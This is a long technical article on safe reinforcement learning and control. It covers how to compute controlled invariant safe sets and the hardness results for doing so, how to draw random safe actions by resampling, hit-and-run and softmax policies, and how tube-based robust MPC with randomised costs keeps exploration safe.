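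The last column of the table comes from running the recursion in the opposite direction. It starts with the upright position alone and repeatedly adds the states from which the agent can reach the current set. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) points out that an agent can stay forever in any of these growing sets, so the designer can stop after any pass and miss only some safe states. Engineers mostly use such inner approximations.

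According to Rungger and Tabuada, the original recursion ends for some linear systems without disturbances if two conditions hold. The equations must form simple chains, in which each component takes on the value of the next and the action sets the last, and the permitted states and actions must form boxes or finite unions of boxes. For general polytopes around the origin, one of the most common settings, the recursion may never end, even when the agent has full control of the system and there are no disturbances.

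Fixing the agent's later behaviour makes the safe set easier to compute, but also smaller. Zanon and Gros use a known result that the recursion ends after finitely many passes if the agent always follows a linear rule that stabilises the system and the origin lies in the interior of the constraint set. If the pole's controller always chooses a = −1.5x, the lean halves at each step, but the rule stays within the limits on a only for leans up to 2/3. The set therefore leaves out leans between 2/3 and 1, although other choices of a would keep the pole safe from there.

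### The cost of each pass

Even a finite recursion can take a lot of computation. *On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) shows that, in a linear model, the states from which the agent can reach a polytope are the projection of a set of state–action pairs. Each pass therefore has to eliminate the action variables, and the next pass starts from the resulting inequalities. This is quick in few dimensions. For constraint sets made of several polytopes, Rungger and Tabuada warn that the computation time can grow exponentially with the number of passes, although they also give a nontrivial example in which their method terminates.

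For nonlinear systems, a program can divide the possible states into small cells and apply the recursion to them. Because it only marks each cell as safe or unsafe, the difficulty comes from the number of cells rather than the shape of the set. With 100 cells per dimension, the cart needs 10,000 cells for its distance and speed. A drone with twelve state components, describing its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, would need 10²⁴. A related method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, computes how close the system must come to failure from each state, typically also on a grid. Goodall writes that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, which makes it impractical for large systems.

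In some systems, the states can be partly ordered by safety, which reduces the work. A cart is never safer when it is closer to the wall or moving faster, so we only need to store the smallest safe distance for each speed, which takes 100 numbers instead of 10,000 cells. *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (2026) uses this idea for systems that preserve such an order from one step to the next. This removes only one dimension, so the drone would still need 10²² numbers even if its motion had this property.

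Another compromise is to approximate the safe set with intervals. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) describes a method that covers the permitted states with boxes and stops refining them at a chosen precision. The method always finishes, but it yields an outer approximation, which may include unsafe states.

### Proofs that the problem is hard

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove these computational demands in every case. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (Villanueva and Houska, 2026) studies a problem that looks easier than computing S: deciding whether an agent can always stay inside a polytope described by inequalities, given a linear system without disturbances and limits on the agent's actions. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm solves this problem in every case unless P = NP.

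In a coNP-complete problem, a "no" answer has a short proof, but finding out whether such a proof exists is as hard as any problem of this kind. Here the proof is a corner of the polytope from which no permitted action leads back inside, with a short calculation that confirms it. The right corner can be hard to find because there may be so many to check. A cube in 30 dimensions has 60 faces but more than a billion corners.

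The question becomes easy if the list of corners is given. Solving a set of linear programs then finds an action for each corner that keeps it inside the polytope. Any other point in the polytope is a weighted average of corners, and the same weighted average of their actions keeps that point inside.

The recursion has to solve this problem every time it checks whether it has finished, because a pass removes nothing exactly when the agent can stay inside the current set. Computing S exactly is at least as hard. Given a fast method for computing S, we could answer Villanueva and Houska's question for any polytope by checking whether the method returns the whole polytope.

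Villanueva and Houska's proof translates a geometric problem into a control problem. Freund and Orlin showed in 1985 that it is hard to decide whether a polytope given by inequalities fits inside one given by its corners, and the problem remains hard when the inner polytope is a cube. Villanueva and Houska construct a system that starts at a point in the cube and must reach zero by subtracting a weighted average of the outer polytope's corners. The system can do this from every point in the cube if and only if the cube fits inside the outer polytope. Tiwary's proof about shadows uses the same containment problem, so the eliminations and the recursion are hard for related reasons.

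Engineers often replace general polytopes with zonotopes, which are sums of line segments. A square is the sum of two segments and a cube the sum of three. A zonotope needs little storage, since a program keeps only its centre and segments, but it can have far more facets than segments. Twenty segments in ten dimensions can produce up to 335,920 facets. One way to verify that a system stays in a zonotope is to compute the zonotope it can reach in one step and check that this lies within the original. *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* (Kulmburg and Althoff) proves that this check is hard in the same sense. It also gives exact methods that are efficient when the number of dimensions, or the number of segments in one of the two zonotopes, is fixed.

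These results all concern the worst case, and typical problems may be easier. In *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) examined a quick test of whether one zonotope lies within another, which needs only one linear program. If the test succeeds, the first zonotope certainly lies within the second. If it fails, the first may still lie within the second, so an error can make the designer too cautious but never unsafe. They describe the test as surprisingly accurate in practice and prove a bound on its error.

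Such approximations also have limits. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised method for estimating how far a zonotope can grow before it leaves a convex body. In d dimensions, the estimate is accurate to within a factor proportional to √(d / log d). The paper also shows that no efficient method can do better in general if it can only test whether individual points lie in the convex body.

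### A different set in every state

If a designer has computed S and it is a polytope, the inequalities for S and the momentary constraints are enough to define the safe action set under the one-step test. Many of them may be irrelevant in a particular state. But their limits shift as the state changes, so the shape of the set changes too.

The safe action set can change shape as a robot moves across a diamond-shaped floor. The floor consists of the points with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 3, and at each step the robot can move by up to 1 in each coordinate. It can always stand still, so the whole floor is safe. At the center, (0, 0), every move is safe, so the set is a square. At (1.5, 0), the edges of the floor cut off two corners of the square and leave a hexagon. At (3, 0), a corner of the floor, the safe moves form a triangle with a quarter of the square's area.

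The safe set changes more drastically in the pole example. When the pole is upright, every action from −1 to 1 is safe. At a lean of 0.5 the safe set is [−1, 0], and at a lean of 1 it contains only the action −1. The agent then has no other safe action to try, although the state itself is safe.

With obstacles, the number of pieces can also change from one state to the next. After the vehicle in the swerve example has moved to y = 1, its next action must lie between 0.5 and 1, and it can no longer pass on the other side. If it has moved only to y = 0.5, the only safe action left is 1. A description of the safe set for all states must cover every such change, which is why Gros and colleagues consider the set prohibitively difficult to compute explicitly in general.

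### When the set is easy to find

Some problems have a simple safe set. If the action is a single number and the set is convex, the safe set is an interval, however many inequalities led to it. For a linear planning problem, the interval's ends can be found without elimination by solving two linear programs, one for the smallest first action that begins an acceptable plan and one for the largest. The same works for several motors if neither the constraints nor the machine's motion link them, because the safe set is then a box. Li and colleagues demonstrate their method on a car that follows another one, where the state has only three components (the gap, the relative speed and the car's own speed) and the action is a single acceleration.

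In small finite problems, a program can compute the set exactly. It lists every permitted action in every state and deletes those that can break a rule at the next step. It then deletes every action that can lead to a state with no actions left, and repeats this until nothing changes. The process must end because the list is finite and every pass but the last shortens it.

In a version of the cart with whole-number distances from 0 to 20, speeds from 0 to 5 and accelerations of −1, 0 or 1, there are 126 states, so the list has at most 378 entries. If the cart is at distance 5 with speed 3 and keeps its speed, it arrives at distance 2, still with speed 3. From there, keeping its speed or accelerating takes it through the wall, so the first pass deletes both actions. Braking takes it to distance 0 with speed 2, where every action leads to a crash, so the second pass deletes braking too. The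 third pass therefore deletes the original action, which the first two passes had kept.

The finished list gives the safe actions in each state, so the agent can pick one of them at random. It is the mask of ones and zeros from the first section, with long-term consequences already taken into account. The list can also form the basis of a shield, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe.

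*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) builds such a shield for continuous states and a finite number of actions. It requires safety with high probability over a limited number of steps, which is weaker than the strict definition. The method evaluates the states on a lattice of points and bounds the error between them, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does with grids. With only ten points per dimension, the cart would need 100 points and the drone 10¹².

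## Why is it hard to draw a random action from the safe set?

Testing whether a single action is safe is often easy, even when nobody can list all the safe actions. But to explore, the agent has to pick a safe action at random, and many learning methods also require the probability of that pick.

### What a random policy must provide

Forces and angles vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero. Programs therefore represent a random policy by its density π(a|s), the probability per unit of length, area or volume around action a in state s. Learning adjusts the policy's parameters θ, such as the weights in a planner's cost function.

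The policy gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises the expected total cost J fastest, so the agent moves θ the opposite way. Gros and Zanon write it as

∇J = E[∇log π(a|s) · δ], where δ = ℓ(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s).

The symbol ∇ denotes the derivative with respect to θ. V(s) is the total cost that the agent expects from state s onwards, so δ is how much the cost of taking action a exceeded the expected cost. The factor ∇log π(a|s), called the score, is the direction in which θ must change to make action a more likely. Moving θ against ∇J therefore makes actions with higher-than-expected costs less likely. If the policy adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a mean action θ, the score is (a − θ)/σ².

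A learning method may thus require a cheap way to draw actions, the density of each drawn action, and its score.

| Learning method | Draw | Density | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes | no | no |
| Twin Delayed DDPG | yes | no | no |
| Stochastic policy gradient | yes | no | yes |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | yes | yes | yes |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | yes | yes | yes |

Standard Q-learning fits the action-value function to observed costs and next states without using the probability of the action that led to them. PPO compares an action's density before and after a change in θ to keep each change small. SAC keeps the policy random by rewarding its entropy, the average of −log π. *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) explains that SAC also needs the derivative of the drawn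 action with respect to θ.

All of this is easy when the safe set is a box and the noise on each component is independent, because the density is then a product of one-dimensional densities. If the safe set links the components, the density no longer factors this way.

### Resampling until an action is safe

The most obvious method is to draw an action, test it, and draw again if it is unsafe. Gros and Zanon draw from a density ϱ centred on a planner's action, such as a normal distribution. To test a drawn action, they check whether the planning problem still has a solution with that action as its first step, so each draw requires solving one feasibility problem.

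The accepted actions follow the density

π(a|s) = ϱ(a) / μ,

where μ is the probability mass that ϱ places on the safe set, or equivalently the share of draws that pass the test. Taking the logarithm and then the derivative gives the score

∇log π = ∇log ϱ − ∇μ/μ.

The second term can reverse the sign of the score. The cart at distance 6 and speed 3 has the safe set [−1, 0]. Suppose the planner chooses −0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 54 per cent of the draws are safe. For the action −0.2, the first term of the score is −0.4. Taken alone, this would mean that raising the mean makes the action less likely. But the full score is about +0.75, so raising the mean makes it more likely. This is because the test removes everything above 0, which lowers the average accepted action to about −0.39, and −0.2 is above that average.

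The correction ∇μ/μ is the same for every action in a given state. If V is exact, δ averages to zero over the policy's actions, so the correction drops out of the stochastic policy gradient on average. In practice, the correction may not cancel, because V is an estimate and the average is taken over a limited number of actions. PPO and SAC also use the density itself. In three simulated tasks, Stolz and colleagues found that policies trained with the uncorrected density mostly failed to learn.

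For the cart, a table of the normal distribution gives μ. For several linked components, μ is an integral over the whole safe set, and Gros and Zanon see no way to evaluate it except by sampling. If one draw in 1,000 is safe, the agent needs about 100,000 tests to estimate μ to within roughly 10 per cent. Standard numerical integration is impractical in high dimensions because, as Stolz and colleagues note, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Estimating ∇μ is generally harder than estimating μ.

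Drawing actions until one is safe can also be slow. If half the range is safe in each of ten independent dimensions, only 1 draw in 1,024 is safe. At 5 milliseconds per feasibility problem, finding a safe action would take about five seconds on average, and more than fifteen seconds one time in twenty. If the dimensions are known to be independent, a program can resample each one separately and finish after about 20 tries in total. Separate resampling doesn't work for the machine whose joints share a battery, because their combined limit is |a₁| + … + |aₙ| ≤ 1. The safe set then fills 1/n! of the surrounding box, which is a sixth for three joints and less than one part in three million for ten.

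Reducing the noise added to a safe action usually raises the acceptance rate but also reduces exploration. Smaller noise doesn't help if the planner's action lies in a corner of the safe set, which is common because the action that best meets the planner's objective is often at the limit of several constraints at once. Where ten constraints meet at right angles, as in the corner of a box, 1 draw in 1,024 is accepted however small the noise is.

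In *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025) use resampling because it works with any standard learning method. They warn that the sampler can get stuck when the acceptance rate is low, so they add a second learning objective that raises the rate during training. The agent must still get through early training, when the rate may be lowest.

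### Weighting actions by the planner's cost

Gros and Zanon also consider a softmax policy, which makes cheap actions more likely than expensive ones:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(−Φ(a)),

where Φ(a) is the cost of the best plan that begins with a. An action whose best plan costs 2 units more than another's is about seven times less likely. Unsafe actions have infinite cost and so probability zero. The planner's cost also contains a barrier, a term that rises steeply near the edge of the constraints and keeps Φ smooth.

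This policy is attractive because Gros and Zanon's formula for its score, −∇Φ(a), takes little computation once the planner has found the best plan for action a. Here ∇Φ is the derivative of Φ with respect to θ. The exact score also includes the average of ∇Φ over the actions the policy might draw, because the density must integrate to one. Like the mass correction in resampling, this average is the same for every action in a state, so it drops out of the policy gradient if V is exact.

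Drawing an action from the softmax is the expensive part. No formula turns a uniform random number into an action with the right density, so the agent has to use a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each point depends only on the one before. In the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the program

1. starts from a safe action a,
2. proposes a random action a′ near it and solves the planning problem to find Φ(a′),
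3. moves to a′ if it is cheaper, and otherwise moves with probability exp(Φ(a) − Φ(a′)),
4. repeats from the action it has reached.

After enough repetitions, the current action has nearly the desired distribution, whatever the starting point. Each repetition solves an optimisation problem, and Gros and Zanon expect many repetitions for every action the agent takes. Evaluating Φ requires no optimisation if the planner plans only one action and has explicit inequalities for the safe set, but a designer with such inequalities has already solved the problem of the previous section.

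Gros and Zanon therefore prefer to add a random term to the planner's cost function and solve the problem once per action, although this method has its own complications.

### Drawing whole plans

Another idea is to sample from the set of safe plans instead of the set of safe actions. The designer knows the inequalities for whole plans before eliminating any variables, and the first action of a safe plan is always safe. So the agent could draw a safe plan uniformly and keep only its first action.

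The resulting actions are safe but far from uniform. Take a machine that must share one unit of fuel between two steps, so that a₀ and a₁ are non-negative and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 1. Every a₀ from 0 to 1 is safe, since the machine can use nothing in the second step. The plans form a triangle. Above a₀ = 0 the triangle is 1 high, but above a₀ = 0.9 it is only 0.1 high, so few plans begin there. A uniformly drawn plan has a first action with density

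p(a₀) = 2(1 − a₀).

Actions above 0.9 make up a tenth of the safe set but appear in only 1 per cent of the draws.

Longer plans make this worse. With n steps sharing the same fuel, the chance that the first action exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ. The share of draws above 0.5 is 25 per cent for two steps, 3 per cent for five and 0.1 per cent for ten. With ten steps, half of all first actions are below 0.07. The safe action set is [0, 1] in every case, but which actions the agent tries depends on the plan's length, which the designer may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

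The general rule is

p(a₀) = (volume of the safe continuations of a₀) / (volume of all safe plans).

Each action gets a weight proportional to the volume of its continuations. If the plans form a convex set, the weights cannot have two separate peaks, because projecting a log-concave density onto fewer dimensions gives another log-concave density, a theorem quoted in *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (Vempala, 2026). The weights typically shrink towards the ends of the safe set, where an action leaves little freedom for later actions.

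A preference for actions that keep many options open limits what the agent learns, though a designer might welcome it. An agent that almost never uses half its fuel at once will learn almost nothing about doing so, even if that turns out to be the best policy. To undo the bias, the agent could keep each draw with a probability inversely proportional to the volume of its continuations. For the ten-step plans, this means computing a nine-dimensional volume for each draw and discarding most draws, because the density near a₀ = 0 is 512 times as high as at 0.5.

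Drawing the plans in the first place is also hard. If the agent draws ten fuel amounts independently between 0 and 1, they fit the budget about once in 3.6 million tries. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) describes the same problem for robots, where the probability that uniformly sampled actions form a feasible trajectory decays exponentially with the trajectory's length.

### Random walks inside a convex set

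A better method for convex sets starts from one safe point and moves around inside the set. The most widely used version is hit-and-run, which Kook and Vempala (2026), in *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run*, trace to two independent proposals around 1980. Each step has two parts:

1. Choose a direction at random and find the points where the line in that direction leaves the set.
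2. Move to a uniformly random point on the segment between them.

After many steps, the position is close to uniformly distributed over the set. *Oracle-based Uniform Sampling from Convex Bodies* (2025) also describes the simpler ball walk, which picks a random point in a small ball around the current one and moves there if the point is inside the set. This membership test is all the ball walk needs. Hit-and-run also needs the two ends of the segment, which it can find by repeating the test along the line. Halving the search range ten times locates each end to about a thousandth of the initial range.

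The walk can avoid the bias towards actions with many continuations by running on the first actions alone. If the planning problem is linear, two linear programs at each step find the ends of the segment, as they do for the safe interval of a single motor, without eliminating the later actions. The computation for a draw then depends on how many steps the walk needs.

That number is the mixing time. The first algorithm with a proven polynomial bound, by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, had a complexity of n²³ in n dimensions, which made it far too slow to run. Kook and Vempala proved that hit-and-run needs on the order of n² log n steps, times a factor that grows slowly with the desired accuracy. Their result holds from any interior starting point, for convex sets that contain a ball of radius 1 and are about equally wide in every direction. *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (2026) also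 gives a nearly quadratic bound for such sets if the starting distribution is not too far from uniform.

A random walk needs more steps to explore a long, thin set. Suppose a robot's two wheel speeds, a₁ and a₂, lie between 0 and 1 and must differ by at most 0.01 to keep it on a narrow ledge. Coordinate hit-and-run, a variant that changes one component at a time, can change a wheel's speed by at most 0.02 per step, so it needs on the order of 10,000 steps to wander from one end of this set to the other. Rescaling the set to make it roughly round speeds up the walk, but finding the right scaling takes further tests.

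Coordinate hit-and-run is quick for the shared fuel budget. Each step picks one of the n amounts at random and replaces it with a uniform draw between 0 and the fuel left over by the others. *A Tale of Two Walks* (2026) proves that about n log n steps are enough, whereas Kook and Vempala's general bound for the same set is about n³ log n. A general bound can therefore be far higher than the number of steps a particular machine needs, but a designer who cannot describe the safe set has little else to rely on.

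An exploring agent may also need many more membership tests per point than most users of these walks. *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin* (2026) gives about n³·⁵ tests for the first nearly uniform point from a convex set in n dimensions and about n² for each later one, leaving out constants and logarithms. In ten dimensions these are about 3,200 and 100. A statistician who wants a million points from one set needs the larger number of tests only once. The agent takes one action, arrives in a new state with a new safe set, and may need the larger number again.

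Better algorithms cannot reduce the number of tests much if they rely on membership tests alone. Vempala proved that, for some convex sets, every randomised algorithm whose output is nearly uniform needs at least on the order of n²/log² n tests. The sets in the proof are slanted boxes, whose opposite faces are parallel but whose adjacent faces need not meet at right angles. A program given the inequalities that define such a box could sample it immediately by drawing a point in an ordinary box and slanting it. Sampling is hard here only because the algorithm knows the set just through a test, which is how an agent usually knows its safe actions.

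Stolz and colleagues compared resampling with hit-and-run on 6,000 random polytopes in two to six dimensions, each with a normal distribution to sample from. Hit-and-run usually took longer, but its times varied less, and resampling was occasionally extremely slow. Resampling up to 100 times before switching to hit-and-run removed the extreme cases and, in the lower dimensions, also reduced the typical time. Every polytope was given by explicit inequalities, so testing whether a point lay inside it took only a few multiplications. If each test required solving a planning problem, all the methods would take much longer.

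### Drawing a point does not give its density

The density of a uniform draw is one divided by the volume of the safe set, and hit-and-run doesn't compute that volume. Computing it exactly is hard even when the inequalities are known. Gunluk (2026), in *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes*, cites Dyer and Frieze's result that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. It remains #P-hard for a cube cut by a single linear inequality, which is the braking-and-steering example with more controls.

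Approximating the volume is easier, but how much easier depends on what the program knows about the set and whether it may use random numbers. Gunluk notes that an efficient deterministic method can approximate the volume of the cube with one cut as closely as desired. If a convex set is known only through a membership test, any deterministic method needs exponentially many steps to approximate its volume, even to within a factor that grows polynomially with the dimension. Randomised methods need only polynomially many steps, and they work by sampling from the set. By Vempala's lower bound, they still need at least about n²/log² n tests to estimate the volume within a factor of two.

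A policy-gradient method also cannot improve a uniform policy if the safe set does not depend on θ, because the density then does not depend on θ either and the score is zero for every action. The agent needs a density that depends on θ, such as a normal distribution restricted to the safe set. Hit-and-run can sample from this distribution too, by drawing from the normal density along each segment instead of uniformly, but the density again contains the unknown mass μ.

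### When the safe set is in pieces

Random walks work even less well when obstacles split the safe set into separate pieces. In the swerve example, the safe sideways moves are [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1]. A ball walk whose steps are shorter than 1 can never cross the gap. If it starts at the planner's action, it explores only the side the planner chose, and the agent never learns whether passing on the other side is better.

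Hit-and-run can jump between separate pieces of the safe set only if its line meets both pieces and the program looks beyond the first boundary. The line always meets both in one dimension, but in ten dimensions a random line through one small piece will usually miss the other. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) handles lines whose safe part is split into several segments by drawing a point from a wide range on the line. If the point is outside the set, the method narrows the range towards the current position and draws again. The walk still approaches a uniform distribution in the limit, but it mixes more slowly than in a convex set.

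*Hit-and-Run for Sampling and Planning in Non-Convex Spaces* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Gabillon and colleagues, 2016) proves a bound on the number of steps for some non-convex sets. The set has to be a smooth, volume-preserving deformation of a ball, with a boundary that doesn't bend too sharply. The number of steps is then at most proportional to n⁶, where n is the number of dimensions, times a factor that grows with the amount of deformation. In ten dimensions, n⁶ is a million, compared with 100 for n². A set shaped like two rooms joined by a narrow passage requires a strong deformation, which makes the bound larger. The theorem doesn't cover two rooms with no passage, because a ball can't be smoothly deformed into separate pieces.

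If the program has a list of convex pieces, it can choose one with probability proportional to its mass and then sample inside it, as Stolz and colleagues suggest. This is easy for the two swerves because the intervals have equal length. In general, the program needs every piece and its mass, and ten rectangular obstacles already gave about a million combinations of sides to check. For other non-convex sets, Stolz and colleagues use resampling, which doesn't depend on the shape of the set. In the swerve example, resampling accepts half the draws without wind and one in ten when gusts narrow the safe moves to [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1].

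### Is a uniform draw the right aim?

A uniform draw can favour different safe actions depending on how the designer describes them. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 50 metres from a wall and must choose one constant deceleration. Any value from 4 to 8 metres per second squared is safe. If the agent draws the deceleration uniformly, half of its choices are above 6. The designer could instead let the agent choose the stopping distance, which ranges from 25 to 50 metres for the same set of safe actions. A uniform draw of the distance gives a deceleration above 6 only a third of the time, because the car would have to stop within 33.3 metres.

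One response is to make the results of the actions uniform. *C-Uniform Trajectory Sampling For Fast Motion Planning* (2024) gives an example in which a vehicle is equally likely to start in any of five neighbouring regions. It can stay where it is or move up to two regions left or right, so it can reach nine regions in total. If all five moves are equally likely, the vehicle ends up in the middle region 20 per cent of the time and in each outermost region 4 per cent of the time. To make all nine regions equally likely, a vehicle that starts in the leftmost region must choose the farthest move left with probability 5/9, and the probability of that move falls to 1/9 for a vehicle that starts in the rightmost region. The method needs a model of where actions lead, and what counts as uniform depends on how the designer describes the states.

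In high dimensions, uniform draws also tend to land near the boundary of the safe set, where a small error in the model or in the disturbance set could make an action unsafe. Shrinking an n-dimensional convex set by 10 per cent towards a point inside it leaves 0.9ⁿ of its volume. For ten dimensions that is 35 per cent, so nearly two thirds of uniform draws fall in the thin outer layer that the shrinking removes.

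A uniform distribution is still desirable in some cases. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) trains a generator of feasible actions before the agent knows its task, and aims for a uniform distribution so that no feasible action has an advantage. Exploration during learning requires only that the agent try every region of the safe set that might contain better actions, often enough to learn from it. Zanon and Gros describe exploration as picking among the feasible actions with "a given probability distribution", and don't require it to be uniform. Drawing ten-step plans in the fuel example fails even this weaker requirement, because the agent would try the upper half of its safe actions only about once in a thousand steps.

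## How can a planner choose random safe actions without describing the set?

The sampling methods described so far propose an action before testing it, so most of their computation can go to actions that fail. An optimisation program instead returns a point that satisfies its constraints, whatever objective it is given. Zanon and Gros use this for exploration by keeping the constraints of a planner that guarantees safety and making its objective partly random. Each random objective yields one safe action by solving one optimisation problem, without a description of A(s).

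But a planner looks only finitely many steps ahead, and the cart example showed that a finite check can accept a fatal action. The planner's constraints must therefore also cover all later steps. Zanon and Gros take such constraints from tube-based robust MPC, a standard method in control theory.

### A plan with margins

The planner begins with a plan that ignores disturbances. The planned states follow the nominal model

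xₖ₊₁ = A xₖ + B uₖ + b,

starting from the current state. Here u₀, u₁, … are the planned actions, A and B are matrices, and b is a list of constants. (The matrix A is unrelated to the safe action set A(s).)

The real machine will drift away from this path. As in the corridor example, the agent corrects each later action by −K e, where e is the gap between the real and the planned state. With several state variables, the gaps that can arise by step k form a set that follows the recursion

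Eₖ₊₁ = (A − BK) Eₖ + W, with E₀ = {0}.

The first term is the part of the old gap that remains after the correction. Adding W means adding every possible disturbance to every possible remaining gap. The real path therefore stays inside a tube around the planned path, and Eₖ is the cross-section of the tube at step k.

The width of the tube does not depend on the planned actions, so a program can compute it before planning. For each inequality and each step, the program finds how far the worst gap could push the machine towards a violation, and tightens the inequality by that margin. It also tightens the limits on actions, because the correction uses part of each motor's range. If W is a polytope, each margin is the sum of the optimal values of small linear programs, one for each past disturbance, which can be solved in parallel. The planning problem stays the same size as it would be without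 disturbances.

The balanced pole from earlier shows the margins in numbers, now with gusts:

x′ = 2x + a + w, with |a| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2.

With K = 1.5, the correction halves the gap at each step, and the next gust adds up to 0.2. A three-step plan then has these limits:

| Step | Largest gap | Largest correction | Largest planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
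| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

One more limit keeps the agent safe after the plan ends. As before, the rule a = −1.5x stays within the motor's range for leans up to 2/3. Even with gusts, the next lean is then at most 1/3 + 0.2, or about 0.53, so the agent can follow the rule forever. The leans up to 2/3 form the terminal set, where the plan must end. The gap can reach 0.35 by step 3, so the planned lean at that step must be at most 2/3 − 0.35, or about 0.317.

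Working backwards through the limits shows which first actions begin an acceptable plan. The planned lean may be at most (0.317 + 0.55)/2 = 0.433 after two steps and (0.433 + 0.7)/2 = 0.567 after one. At a lean of 0.5, the planner therefore accepts first actions from −1 to −0.433. These actions are an inner approximation of the exact safe set A(s), which extends from −1 to −0.4 because an agent that reacts as well as possible can withstand these gusts from any lean up to 0.8. Computing the set of feasible first actions for a machine with several motors would mean eliminating the later actions. The planner never computes this set, because it only has to find one plan that respects the limits.

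### Why the next problem also has a solution

After taking the first action, the agent discards the rest of the plan and solves a new problem from the state it has reached. If the old problem had a solution, so does the new one. The standard proof builds such a solution from the old plan by dropping the first action, correcting the others for the disturbance that just occurred, and adding one action from the terminal controller at the end.

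Suppose the pole leans by 0.5 and the plan is −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, which should bring the lean to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent takes the action −0.6, but the worst gust leaves the lean at 0.6 instead of 0.4. Correcting for this gap of 0.2 changes the next action from −0.5 to −0.8. That would have broken the limit of 0.7 at step 1 of the old plan, but it is now the first action of the new plan, where the limit is 1. The gap then shrinks to 0.1, so −0.4 becomes −0.55, which is within the limit of 0.7. These two actions bring the planned lean to 0.25. The terminal rule then adds a final action of −0.375, which brings the lean to 0.125, well within the required 0.317.

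The limits work this way for every plan and every gust up to 0.2. Each remaining action moves up one place, where its limit is looser by exactly the largest correction one gust can require, 0.3 for the first and 0.15 for the second. Repeating the argument at every step establishes recursive feasibility, and also safety, because the agent only takes the first action of a feasible plan.

The proof assumes that every real disturbance lies in W, which no finite amount of data can guarantee. It also assumes that the planner's parameters stay fixed, but learning changes them, which could leave the planner without a solution. Zanon and Gros suggest accepting an update only if the planner still has a solution afterwards, shrinking the update until it does, or adding feasibility as a constraint when computing the update. They did not encounter this problem in their simulations.

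If a disturbance falls outside W, the planner may find no feasible plan, and the controller would stop working. To prevent this, Zanon and Gros let the planned states violate the tightened constraints, with a penalty proportional to the violation. If the penalty is large enough, allowing violations changes the planner's output only when no feasible plan exists.

### Adding a random term to the cost

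The proof uses only the constraints, so the agent can plan with a different cost at every step without losing feasibility. To explore, Zanon and Gros solve the usual planning problem with an extra term in the cost, which is either

ρ‖u₀ − q‖ or q·u₀,

where q is random. The distance term pulls the first action towards the random point q with strength ρ. The linear term pushes it in a random direction. On steps without exploration, the agent leaves the extra term out, and it can switch between the two modes at any time because both use the same constraints.

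Gros and Zanon use the linear term and draw the random vector d from a simple distribution, such as a normal one. They describe d as a disturbance of the gradient, since adding d·u₀ to the cost adds d to its gradient. Choosing an action this way takes one optimisation, or two if the learning method also needs the action the planner would have chosen without the disturbance. Resampling needed about a thousand feasibility problems per action in the earlier example with ten independent dimensions.

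If the constraints are also relaxed during exploration, the penalty for a violation must exceed any improvement in the random term that the violation could bring. The gradient of the distance term never exceeds ρ in magnitude, so a large enough penalty always works. In the linear term, a normally distributed q is occasionally very large, so no fixed penalty is large enough for every draw.

### Where the random actions land

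A uniformly distributed q does not produce uniformly distributed actions. The cart at distance 6 and speed 2, with gusts of up to 0.5, has the safe set [−1, −0.3]. Suppose the planner's constraints reproduce this interval exactly, q is uniform between −1 and 1, and the random term is so strong that the planner's original cost no longer matters.

The distance version then returns the safe action closest to q, which is q itself if q is safe. For the 65 per cent of possible q values that lie above −0.3, it returns −0.3. The linear version minimises q·u₀, so it returns only −1 when q is positive and only −0.3 when q is negative.

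The planner's original cost softens this. Suppose that the best plan beginning with action a costs (a + 0.6)², so that the planner would choose −0.6 by itself. Adding q·a moves the minimum to −0.6 − q/2, and the planner returns this action unless it lies outside the safe set. The scale of q then decides how the draws divide:

| Cost of the first action | Exactly −1 | In between | Exactly −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
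| Distance term alone, q from −1 to 1 | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Linear term alone, q from −1 to 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Linear term plus (a + 0.6)², q from −1 to 1 | 10% | 70% | 20% |
| Linear term plus (a + 0.6)², q from −10 to 10 | 46% | 7% | 47% |

The distance term combines less smoothly with the original cost. With ρ = 0.4, the original cost keeps the action within 0.2 of −0.6. The planner returns q itself in 20 per cent of draws, −0.4 in 70 per cent and −0.8 in 10 per cent. Most draws still land on two values, although both are now inside the safe set. The agent never tries the safe actions near either end. Squaring the distance would spread the draws out more, because the planner would return a weighted average of q and −0.6, cut off at the ends of the safe set.

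A scale that works well in one state can fail in another. Suppose the planner's cost is (a − 0.2)², which favours speeding up. With q between −1 and 1, the linear term moves the minimum to between −0.3 and 0.7. Only −0.3 is safe in that range, so the planner returns it on every draw. The agent stops exploring, although its safe set is as large as before. With q between −3 and 3, about 23 per cent of the draws would land inside the safe interval, but the designer would have to know that this state needs a larger scale.

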